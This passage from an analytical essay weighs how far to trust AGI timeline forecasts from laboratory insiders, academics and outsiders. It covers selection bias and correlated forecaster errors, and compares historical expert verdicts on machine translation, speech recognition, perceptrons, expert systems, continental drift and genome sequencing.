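The obvious problem with the expectations of people inside the laboratories is that they have money at stake. OpenAI published its plan for an automated researcher on the same day that it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. 新智元 doubts that this was a coincidence, and observes that OpenAI tends to publish a grand narrative alongside each important corporate step. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares too. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies praising their technology "can come off like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is investors' slang for promoting something you already own.

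Recruitment gives leaders another reason to predict AGI soon. Talented researchers have plenty of offers, and a company that expects to build the most important technology in history is more exciting than one that expects to improve office software. Rivalry is also a reason, because a leader who forecasts AGI in 2045 while his competitors say 2028 will look as if he is losing. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis called the present situation "the most ferocious competitive environment" in a talk at Stanford in June.

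Selection can produce a biased workforce even if everyone in it is honest. People who believe AGI is near are more likely to want to work on it or make it safe. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Such practices are an excellent reason to choose an employer, but they appeal most to people who already think AI will be powerful and dangerous.

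Suppose that one in five qualified researchers expects AGI within five years, and that these people are five times as likely as the others to join a leading laboratory. Then 56% of the laboratory's staff will expect AGI within five years:

0.2 × 5 ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.56

In this example, a view held by a minority outside the laboratories is held by a majority inside them because of who chooses to join, before anyone has seen a secret model. The numbers are invented, but the effect is probably large, because the laboratories have openly pursued AGI for years and people know this when they join.

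People who lead laboratories have also been selected for success. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind's early game-playing system went months without winning a single point at Pong. His money was running out, and he wondered whether he was 20 years too early. Then the system scored a point, and soon it was winning whole games. Later, most people thought predicting protein structures was at least 10 or 20 years away, and DeepMind did it much sooner. Someone with that career has learned to persist when others say a method won't work. That may be the right lesson, but the people whose long shots failed are not running laboratories or giving talks.

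Finally, a thousand insiders are not a thousand independent witnesses. They read the same internal results, talk to each other and move between the same few companies. If people's errors are correlated, averaging more of them helps less than one would expect. For *n* people whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of *r*, the average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

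n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of a hundred forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their forecasts are about as informative as those of two independent people. At a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent is about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation among insiders, but well-known forecasters tend to move together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked a group that includes Amodei, Hassabis and several outsiders. During 2025, nearly all the changes were towards later dates. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who made a change moved to an earlier date. They were presumably reacting to the same model releases, which is reasonable, but it means that a dozen revised forecasts can reflect a single piece of evidence.

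### Whether it is all hype

Many people suspect that insiders don't believe their own forecasts and talk about AGI to raise money. If that were right, we would expect insiders to become less alarmed when they leave, and those who stay to avoid embarrassing their employers.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could threaten humanity by 2030 (Charles, 2026, *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*). According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI years ago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. A pause would be terrible for any AI company's share price.

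Current staff have also spoken against their employers' commercial interests. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected video statements from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported in September that they said their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

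Statements by the companies are weaker evidence. Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents. Altman said in December that he was not very confident that fully automated AI research would go well for people, and he wants limits on how fast and how far it goes. Such limits could also benefit whichever company is already ahead. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he has also discussed with his employees how the industry might develop AI safely. This suggests that he doesn't express concern only to influence the public, although remarks to the whole staff tend to leak and he may have expected these to.

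Amodei's forecasts are a better test of whether laboratory leaders' predictions are just sales talk. FutureSearch found that he moved his predicted date later during 2025, when Anthropic was competing hard for investment. He would have had little reason to do that if he were only trying to attract investors.

Most of these people mean what they say, so the crude version of the hype explanation is wrong, but they could still be mistaken. Although Coxon and Christiano resigned, they went through the same selection as everyone else who joined a laboratory. Palisade's videos feature people who were worried enough to record a statement, so they can't show what a typical employee thinks. Many of the statements are also about danger and give no date. Nanda's 10%, for example, could refer to 2030 or 2060.

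### The same test for academics

Academics have biases too. Most have less access to the best models and cannot afford to train anything comparable. This matters less now that anyone can pay to use a very capable system, but the 76% comes from answers the AAAI's respondents gave in early 2025, when it mattered more.

Many academics have also spent their careers on methods that compete with scaling. A professor who has worked on symbolic reasoning for 20 years has a reason to hope that large neural networks will need it, and the respondents who answered on reasoning strongly favoured combining the two. If AGI requires only more computing power, university researchers have little to contribute, because they don't have the computers. This very likely affects what they find plausible.

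Many academics have also learned from their careers to expect disappointment, whereas Hassabis learned from his to expect success. AI researchers have promised too much before, and the field lost funding and respect when the promises failed. Older academics remember this and taught younger ones to be cautious. An academic who wrongly predicts AGI by 2028 also looks more foolish than one who wrongly predicts that it will take decades, because many others make the second prediction.

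However, some incentives push academics the other way. Excitement about AI brings them students, grants and consulting work, so a professor who calls it overrated is arguing against their own interest. Some of the sceptics' arguments also don't depend on inside access. Anyone can see, for example, that a model's parameters stay fixed when training ends. The head of Google DeepMind agrees that something important is missing, even though he has commercial reasons to say otherwise. Planners should take that more seriously than another hundred survey responses.

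### Critics and outsiders who fit neither group

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system needs to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the consequences of its actions. His criticism was more striking when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending billions on language models. He has since left to found a company that pursues his alternative, so he now has a financial interest in being right, as Altman and Amodei do.

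Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, responded to Huang's announcement in September by pointing to a test he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It consists of ten very different tasks, and AGI Society reports that the two would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and another is to write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality. GPT-6 Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI is well on the way to the first, but nobody has shown that it can do the second. The test is valuable because a critic and a former insider agreed on it in advance, and neither Brockman nor Huang offered anything comparable.

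Some informed outsiders have moved towards the insiders' views. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance that AI can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel, who had been one of the more thoughtful doubters of short timelines, said in November that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil has not moved nearly that far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He has argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, so automating the researchers would speed it up less than many insiders expect. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate all work, so neither academic habit nor hostility to the industry explains his doubts.

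That makes Erdil a sceptic by the standards of the laboratories, but not by those of his profession. In the same debate he gave about a 20% chance that runaway self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't reach 20% until 2039, and their forecast is for a less capable kind of AI. A planner who trusted Erdil over everyone in the laboratories would still have to prepare for about a 20% chance that the people in the laboratories are right.

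## When expert majorities in AI judged a method sufficient or hopeless

AI researchers have judged each other's methods since the 1950s, and many of those judgements are now old enough to check. The best-known ones are told as stories in which every expert called something impossible and then somebody did it. To learn from them, a planner has to find out whether most experts really held that view and exactly what they doubted.

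Hardly anyone polled experts at the time, and impressions are a poor substitute for a poll. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, and what share of their colleagues would say yes. On average they guessed 47%, but only 17% said yes. If researchers can misjudge their own field's current opinion by 30 percentage points, recollections of what "everyone" thought in 1969 deserve little trust.

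People who doubt a method also tend to claim both that it won't reach its goal as it stands, however much more of it people do, and that the wider line of work isn't worth pursuing. Each case below therefore gets separate verdicts on the method and the wider line. The wider line means whatever the doubters wanted people to give up or the enthusiasts wanted people to fund, because funders had to decide whether to support it.

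### Machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade. They wanted advice on whether to continue, so the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

The systems of the time combined a dictionary with rules of grammar. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and one program translated it as "onion/bow" in an article on space biology because its rules gave no way to choose. Another program translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". In a test on physics papers, people who read the raw output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read a human translation. After eight years of work on its system, Georgetown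 University's team still had to correct the output by hand, which took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee thought sudden success very unlikely but admitted nobody could rule it out.

The committee was unanimous, but by then it had only six members. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that two of them had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The field was divided. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, agreed that the existing systems were useless without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come someday.

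Hutchins found that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, although several projects had stopped before it appeared. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on the problem.

Machine translation improved when researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistics drawn from translated text. In the 1980s a group at IBM used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, to estimate which words translate which. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates the wider change to the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM group's leader published 44 years after the ALPAC report, Liberman (2010) described machine translation as "quite workable in many applications".

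ALPAC was right about methods based on dictionaries and rules. It was more careful about the wider line of research than its reputation suggests. It wanted basic research to continue "in the name of science", and Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for the study of language by computer. But Hutchins says the report convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation had failed or would probably never be useful. That conclusion was wrong and went further than the committee had, much as the phrase "dead end" went further than the AAAI's respondents had.

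### Speech recognition

Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition too, this time writing only for himself, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people follow speech largely by guessing from context, so a machine that types whatever anyone says was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He accepted that machines could recognise small vocabularies from a few speakers with about 95% accuracy, but he saw no economic use for such machines. He likened most people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

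There is no evidence that most speech researchers agreed with Pierce, and within a few years the Pentagon's research agency was paying several university groups to work on the problem. But Pierce was powerful, and Bell Laboratories stopped its research. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015) reports that the work resumed only after several years, when a researcher on loan from Japan's telephone company took it up. Liberman thinks that his letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because most other American groups then kept to very limited problems or stayed out of the field.

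IBM kept going, under Fred Jelinek, with a statistical method. Given a recording X, the program looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

P(W) × P(X | W)

Here P(X | W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say those words. Researchers estimate both from large collections of recordings and text. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, but people say the first far more often, so its higher P(W) makes it the better guess. Pierce was right that listeners depend on context, but he overestimated how much intelligence a machine needs to use it. Statistics on which words tend to follow which turned out to capture a good deal of that context.

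Many experts doubted this method too. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that linguists knew such a simple model could not represent any natural language, and that AI experts were even more doubtful. Liberman quotes a professor in MIT's AI laboratory as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." The linguists were right that the model could not represent language, but engineers only needed a good enough approximation.

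Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first widely sold program for dictating ordinary continuous speech, came out in 1997 after 15 years of development. Pierce had been right about the methods of 1969, but it took 28 years to show that he was wrong about speech recognition. The optimists expected success too soon. In 1976 Raj Reddy predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years, but it took longer and cost far less.

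### Single-layer neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Its simplest version had one layer of adjustable parameters. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what such a network could do. Proving the best-known limit takes only a little algebra.

Suppose that a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, which is one of the network's parameters, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t:

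w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

The function called exclusive-or means "one or the other but not both". To compute it, the unit has to meet four conditions:

- When both inputs are 0, it stays off, so 0 ≤ t.
- When only x₁ is 1, it switches on, so w₁ > t.
- When only x₂ is 1, it switches on, so w₂ > t.
- When both inputs are 1, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can therefore satisfy all four conditions, however much data or computation is used to search for them.

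Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the limit. In an example from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), both inputs go straight to the output unit, each with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then subtracts 2 from the total that reaches the output unit.

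| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | off | 1 | on |
| 0 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

Researchers knew by the early 1960s that extra layers would help, but they had difficulty training them. With a single layer, a program can compare the output with the right answer and adjust the weights that caused the error. Nobody knows the right answer for a hidden unit, so there is no obvious way to work out how much of the error came from that unit's weights.

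Backpropagation became the widely used solution. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program can then use calculus to work backwards from the output and find how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known version in 1986. In one experiment from that period, a network learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training steps. Developers still train language models with backpropagation.

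Minsky and Papert's proof about networks with one layer was beyond dispute, but for networks with several layers they had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they invited others to confirm or reject. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

By about 1970 most AI researchers, not just the two authors, were probably working on the assumption that neural networks had no future. Nobody counted them, but their behaviour suggests it. Olazaran describes how two of the leading American groups had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, largely because they could not train networks with several layers. A standard textbook, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts, says that funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing soon after the two authors' book came out.

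Experts were right that single-layer networks were limited, but wrong to dismiss neural networks in general. The theorem seemed to support both conclusions equally, but it applied only to networks with one layer. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". One popular account, The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, even said that the function a single layer could not compute was plain "or", which it computes easily.

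Papert also admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were a waste of money and effort. Both men worked on symbolic AI, which competed with neural networks for funding. Academics who doubt scaling today often work on rival methods too. Minsky and Papert's example suggests that we can trust an interested party's proofs, but should trust their predictions much less.

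The best present objection to current methods is that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Like the exclusive-or problem, this is a real limit on the method as it stands, but it is a limit on neural networks in general only if nobody can add the missing part and train it.

### Neural networks in the 2000s

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks, but many researchers lost interest again. Papert was unimpressed by the network that learned exclusive-or, and in 1988 he called the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated". Neural networks still had some respect in the following decade. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an article from *Communications of the ACM*, mentions a 1996 textbook that listed them among the three main approaches to AI, and by then banks were using one to read cheques.

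In the 2000s many researchers preferred methods with firmer mathematical foundations than neural networks, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Hinton and other neural network researchers have often described how hard it was to publish or get funding. Their accounts may well be accurate, but they are the memories of people who were later proved right, and there is no poll to confirm them.

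Somewhat better evidence comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed visual features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with several layers. It left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Within about two years nearly every leading entry was a neural network.

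This case counts against today's sceptics. The winning network used some new training techniques, but its basic design dated from the 1980s. The biggest changes since then were the availability of 1.2 million labelled photographs and of graphics processors fast enough to train a network on them. Anyone who said in 2005 that the existing design mainly needed more data and computation would have been nearly right. The doubters, however many there were, were wrong about the wider line of research and mostly wrong about the method.

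### Judgements about AI as a whole

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that the field had not delivered what it promised, and he blamed much of the shortfall on the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying every possibility can handle a toy problem, but ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. He most harshly criticized attempts to build general-purpose robots.

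Lighthill was one man from outside the field, and the council published his report alongside replies from researchers who disagreed. One of them, Donald Michie, had the results of what may be AI's first opinion poll. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence had said in 1972 when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the answers:

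| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three in five expected human-level AI by 2022, so Lighthill's pessimism was a minority view among the people he was judging. Even so, one history says that his report led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities, and that funding returned only after a report by a committee under John Alvey in the early 1980s. Historians disagree about how bad these years were elsewhere. Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, considered roughly 1975 to 1985 boom years.

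The AI programs of 1973 failed because of the combinatorial explosion, as Lighthill said they would. But he was wrong that AI was a poor field to invest in, although investors would have needed a lot of patience.

In 2008 the AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Thomas Dietterich, were to consider, among other things, whether machines might reach human-level abilities and whether people might lose control of them. In 2009 Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves in a runaway cycle, and about large-scale loss of control.

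The panel was distinguished, though not a sample of the field, and at least one member had taken human-level AI seriously enough to forecast it. David Waltz, who led the discussions on ethics and law, had published one of only three such forecasts that Muehlhauser's sources list for 1971 to 1992. The members' scepticism was reasonable about the AI of 2009, which was nowhere near improving itself. Whether an intelligence explosion is unlikely in the longer run is still open, but laboratories' reports that AI is speeding up their research make the panel's view look less safe than it did two years ago. Although the panel thought an explosion unlikely, its chairs reported support for more safety research, on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex AI systems.

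### Scaling language models in 2022

The survey by Michael and colleagues is by far the best record of a majority on this list. It ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by publishing at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 327, 73% were academics and 58% were in the United States.

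They judged a very strong statement, that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given the data and computation that "could come to exist this century", would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. One important problem that scaling could not solve would make the statement false. Among those who took a side, 83% disagreed, but they could have done so even if they thought well of scaling.

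Other answers show more clearly what respondents thought. More than 72% said the field concentrated too much on scaling. Half said that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word meanings, would be necessary to solve some important problems. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. That last figure surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems in 2022 owed little to either field.

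Yet 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, but most did not think large models were a dead end or AI was harmless.

They may turn out to be right about the method in a narrow sense. Developers have since made reinforcement learning and extra thinking time much more important, so the systems of 2026 are not just larger versions of those of 2022. The statement's formal deadline is 2100. The majority was not mistaken about the wider line of research, since it already considered large models promising. The half who expected explicit linguistic structure to be necessary look wrong so far, because the leading language models work without it.

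### Symbolic AI in the 1960s

Experts have also been too confident that a method would succeed. Most early AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, writing programs that applied explicit rules and searched for solutions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

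It is hard to tell how many researchers agreed. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of how fast the field would progress, and that optimists may have had more reason to write about the subject. Some famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

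The 1972 poll came after some of the optimism had worn off, but it is the only count of expert opinion from the period. About a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, so the usual story that the whole field thought it was imminent is exaggerated. While 42% expected it to take more than 50 years, the majority expected it sooner and had been proved wrong by 2022.

The people who were right about the method gave good reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component had a function that was easy to describe. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he added that he did not expect imitating networks of nerve cells to produce spectacular results for a decade or two. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a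 long critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser judged to be largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it.

The enthusiasts were wrong to think that the symbolic methods of the 1960s would be enough. The prospects of symbolic AI as a whole are not yet settled. Symbolic programs check the proofs that neural networks now write, and most of the AAAI's participants still expected symbolic techniques to play a large part in human-level reasoning.

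### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system is a symbolic program for a narrow job. Its developers interview specialists and write their knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". By 1986 a system called R1, which worked out which parts each customer's computer order needed, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

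Governments joined in. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In response, the United States formed a research consortium, and Britain funded research following the Alvey report.

The researchers were more doubtful than the people paying them. According to a 1984 article in *Fortune*, Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems used programming techniques about 20 years old, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. That same year, Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than a few years. The panel called the collapse they feared "AI winter".

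Those who worried about expert systems were right. The systems were expensive to maintain, because each new rule could interfere with thousands of others, and they failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the intelligent computers it was meant to build.

Expert systems give today's sceptical majority more support than any of the other cases. Companies and governments were investing heavily in them and they were making real money, while academics who remembered earlier disappointments correctly said that they would not lead to general intelligence. The comparison has limits, though. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about useful narrow products and that few people were predicting human-level AI. More computing power also did little for expert systems, because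 they had to get their knowledge from interviews, one rule at a time.

### What the cases say about the 76%

In the older cases, experts who said that a method would not be enough as it stood were usually right. Rule-based systems could not translate Russian, and single-layer networks could not compute exclusive-or. The AAAI asked the same kind of question about scaling up current approaches, so the 76% deserves a good deal of weight as an answer to that question. The main exception is neural networks in the 2000s, which is the case closest to today's methods.

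Experts who went on to dismiss the wider line of research did much worse. But these cases are famous because the outcome was surprising. Nobody writes the history of a method that experts dismissed in 1970 and everyone then forgot, so the list can't show how often such dismissals are wrong. Counts from other sciences give some indication of that rate. The cases are also not independent. Pierce was behind two of the negative judgements, and Minsky was too hopeful about symbolic AI at about the same time as he was too gloomy about neural networks.

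Safety planners may have less time than the decades that dismissed methods often took to succeed. Those delays were partly caused by the dismissals themselves, because Pierce and Lighthill influenced the people who funded the research. Academic doubt doesn't threaten the funding of current methods in the same way, since the laboratories raise their money from investors and customers. IBM's speech group suggests that a method the authorities have written off can succeed if a company keeps paying for the work. Researchers in the 1970s also had to wait for data and computers that did not yet exist, and today's researchers have far more of both. If current methods lack one component, finding it will probably take much less than the 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the paper that made backpropagation famous, although nobody can say how much less.

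In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the people who made the judgement.

| Case | Evidence of a majority | Method as it then stood | Wider line of work | Time until the outcome was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966: insufficient | Unanimous panel of six; divided field | Right | Panel left it open; the popular reading was wrong | About 40 years |
| Speech recognition, 1969: insufficient | One famous voice; too thin to show a majority | Right | Wrong | 28 years |
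| Single-layer neural networks, 1969: insufficient | Two authors; researchers' moves to other work suggest a majority | Right, by proof | Wrong | 17 years to backpropagation's revival, 43 to ImageNet |
| British AI research, 1973: insufficient | One outsider; the 1972 poll points the other way | Right | Wrong | About 10 years until funding returned, longer for major results |
| Neural networks, 2000s: insufficient | Memories and contest entries; too thin for a count | Mostly wrong | Wrong | Clear by 2012 |
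| Intelligence explosion, 2009: unlikely | 25 chosen experts; too thin to speak for the field | Right about the AI of 2009 | Open | Not yet clear |
| Scaling language models, 2022: insufficient | Poll of 327; 83% of those who took a side | Possibly right; too early to judge | Most did not dismiss it | Not yet clear |
| Symbolic AI, 1960s: sufficient | Famous voices; the 1972 poll shows milder optimism | Wrong | Open, perhaps as one component | About 10 to 15 years for the method |
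| Expert systems and Fifth Generation, 1980s: sufficient | Companies and governments; too thin to show that most researchers agreed | Wrong about intelligent computers, right about narrow uses | Open, as for symbolic AI | About 10 years for the method |

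## What other sciences show about how often majorities are right

In the AI cases, experts who called a method insufficient were usually right about the method as it stood, but they were usually wrong when they also dismissed the wider line of work. There are few such cases, though, and in several of them no clear majority held the view. Other sciences provide more cases, so this section covers eight of their best-known disputes. For each, it covers the same two points as before, whether most experts held the view and exactly what they doubted.

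### Doubted and then achieved

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his time, did not expect much from flying machines. He wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* in 1901 that their arrival depended first of all on whether people would make "the requisite scientific discoveries". One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a bigger machine is harder to keep in the air. In October 1903 he also asked how a pilot could land without wrecking the machine, since it would drop as soon as it stopped.

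The Wright brothers flew that December. The geometry was correct, but it only limits the size of a machine of a given design, and carrying one person doesn't take a very large one. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* cited Newcomb's claim that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machines" and known forces would carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights had used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, so Newcomb was wrong about existing technology as well as about flight. But flying machines were not his field. People who had experimented with them in the 1890s, such as the engineer Octave Chanute and the physicist Samuel Langley, thought the problem solvable, and the US War Department gave Langley $50,000 to try. Nothing suggests that Newcomb spoke for a majority of the people who knew the subject.

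The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is a better example. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected useful power from the atom was talking "moonshine". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, his reason was that experimenters split nuclei by firing protons at them, and accelerating the protons took far more energy than the splitting released. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged.

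Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and within weeks thought of a way around the problem. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, each could split another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going. Chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons in December 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction four years later.

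Rutherford was right about protons, and he had restricted his remark to the means and knowledge of the day, but that restriction soon disappeared. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand, reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. A physicist who had heard Rutherford lecture recalled, in an interview for Web of Stories, that Rutherford had said it would never happen. Two other leading physicists, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, also made discouraging remarks about atomic power in the mid-1930s, so pessimism was probably the majority view, although nobody counted. The outlook had been more hopeful 12 years before Rutherford's remark, when the physicist Owen Richardson told the same association that atomic energy would provide "an illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy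 in the Atom* (1921).

Continental drift is by far the best-documented case of a mistaken majority. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as so united against him that they called the theory unscientific. The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) quotes a 1943 article in which a leading expert on fossil mammals wrote that "almost all paleontologists" thought the fossil evidence opposed drift. He was indignant that people who were not fossil experts would not accept the experts' verdict.

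The people without special competence were right. Evidence from the sea floor changed most minds in the 1960s, although some prominent American academics held out until the late 1970s, according to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*. Wegener's critics were right to doubt his mechanism. He had suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed continents through the ocean floor, and those forces are much too weak. In the modern theory, continents ride on moving plates that include the sea floor.

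European geologists had been more open to continental drift than North American ones. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says this was because few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so the theory answered questions they had never asked. A profession can therefore be nearly unanimous partly because of what its members happen to work on. That applies to the AAAI's mostly academic respondents, and at least as much to the staff of a company that only trains large models. Historians still argue about how the American consensus formed. Many blame a 1926 symposium, but *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, partly because Americans had discussed drift extensively before then.

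The dispute most like the present one was about how to read the human genome. Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only a few hundred letters of DNA at a time, but the genome has about three billion. The public Human Genome Project broke the genome into large pieces, mapped where each piece belonged, and sequenced them one by one. In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997), James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed skipping the map. Laboratories would shred the whole genome at random and read the fragments, and a computer would work out their order from the overlaps.

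Philip Green replied in the same journal that any new approach had to be at least as likely to succeed as the existing one and also offer significant advantages, and that theirs met neither condition. The main technical worry was that around half the human genome consists of sequences that occur in many places, so a program can easily join two fragments that belong far apart. The established researchers rejected the proposal, and Weber and Myers failed to get public money for a pilot project.

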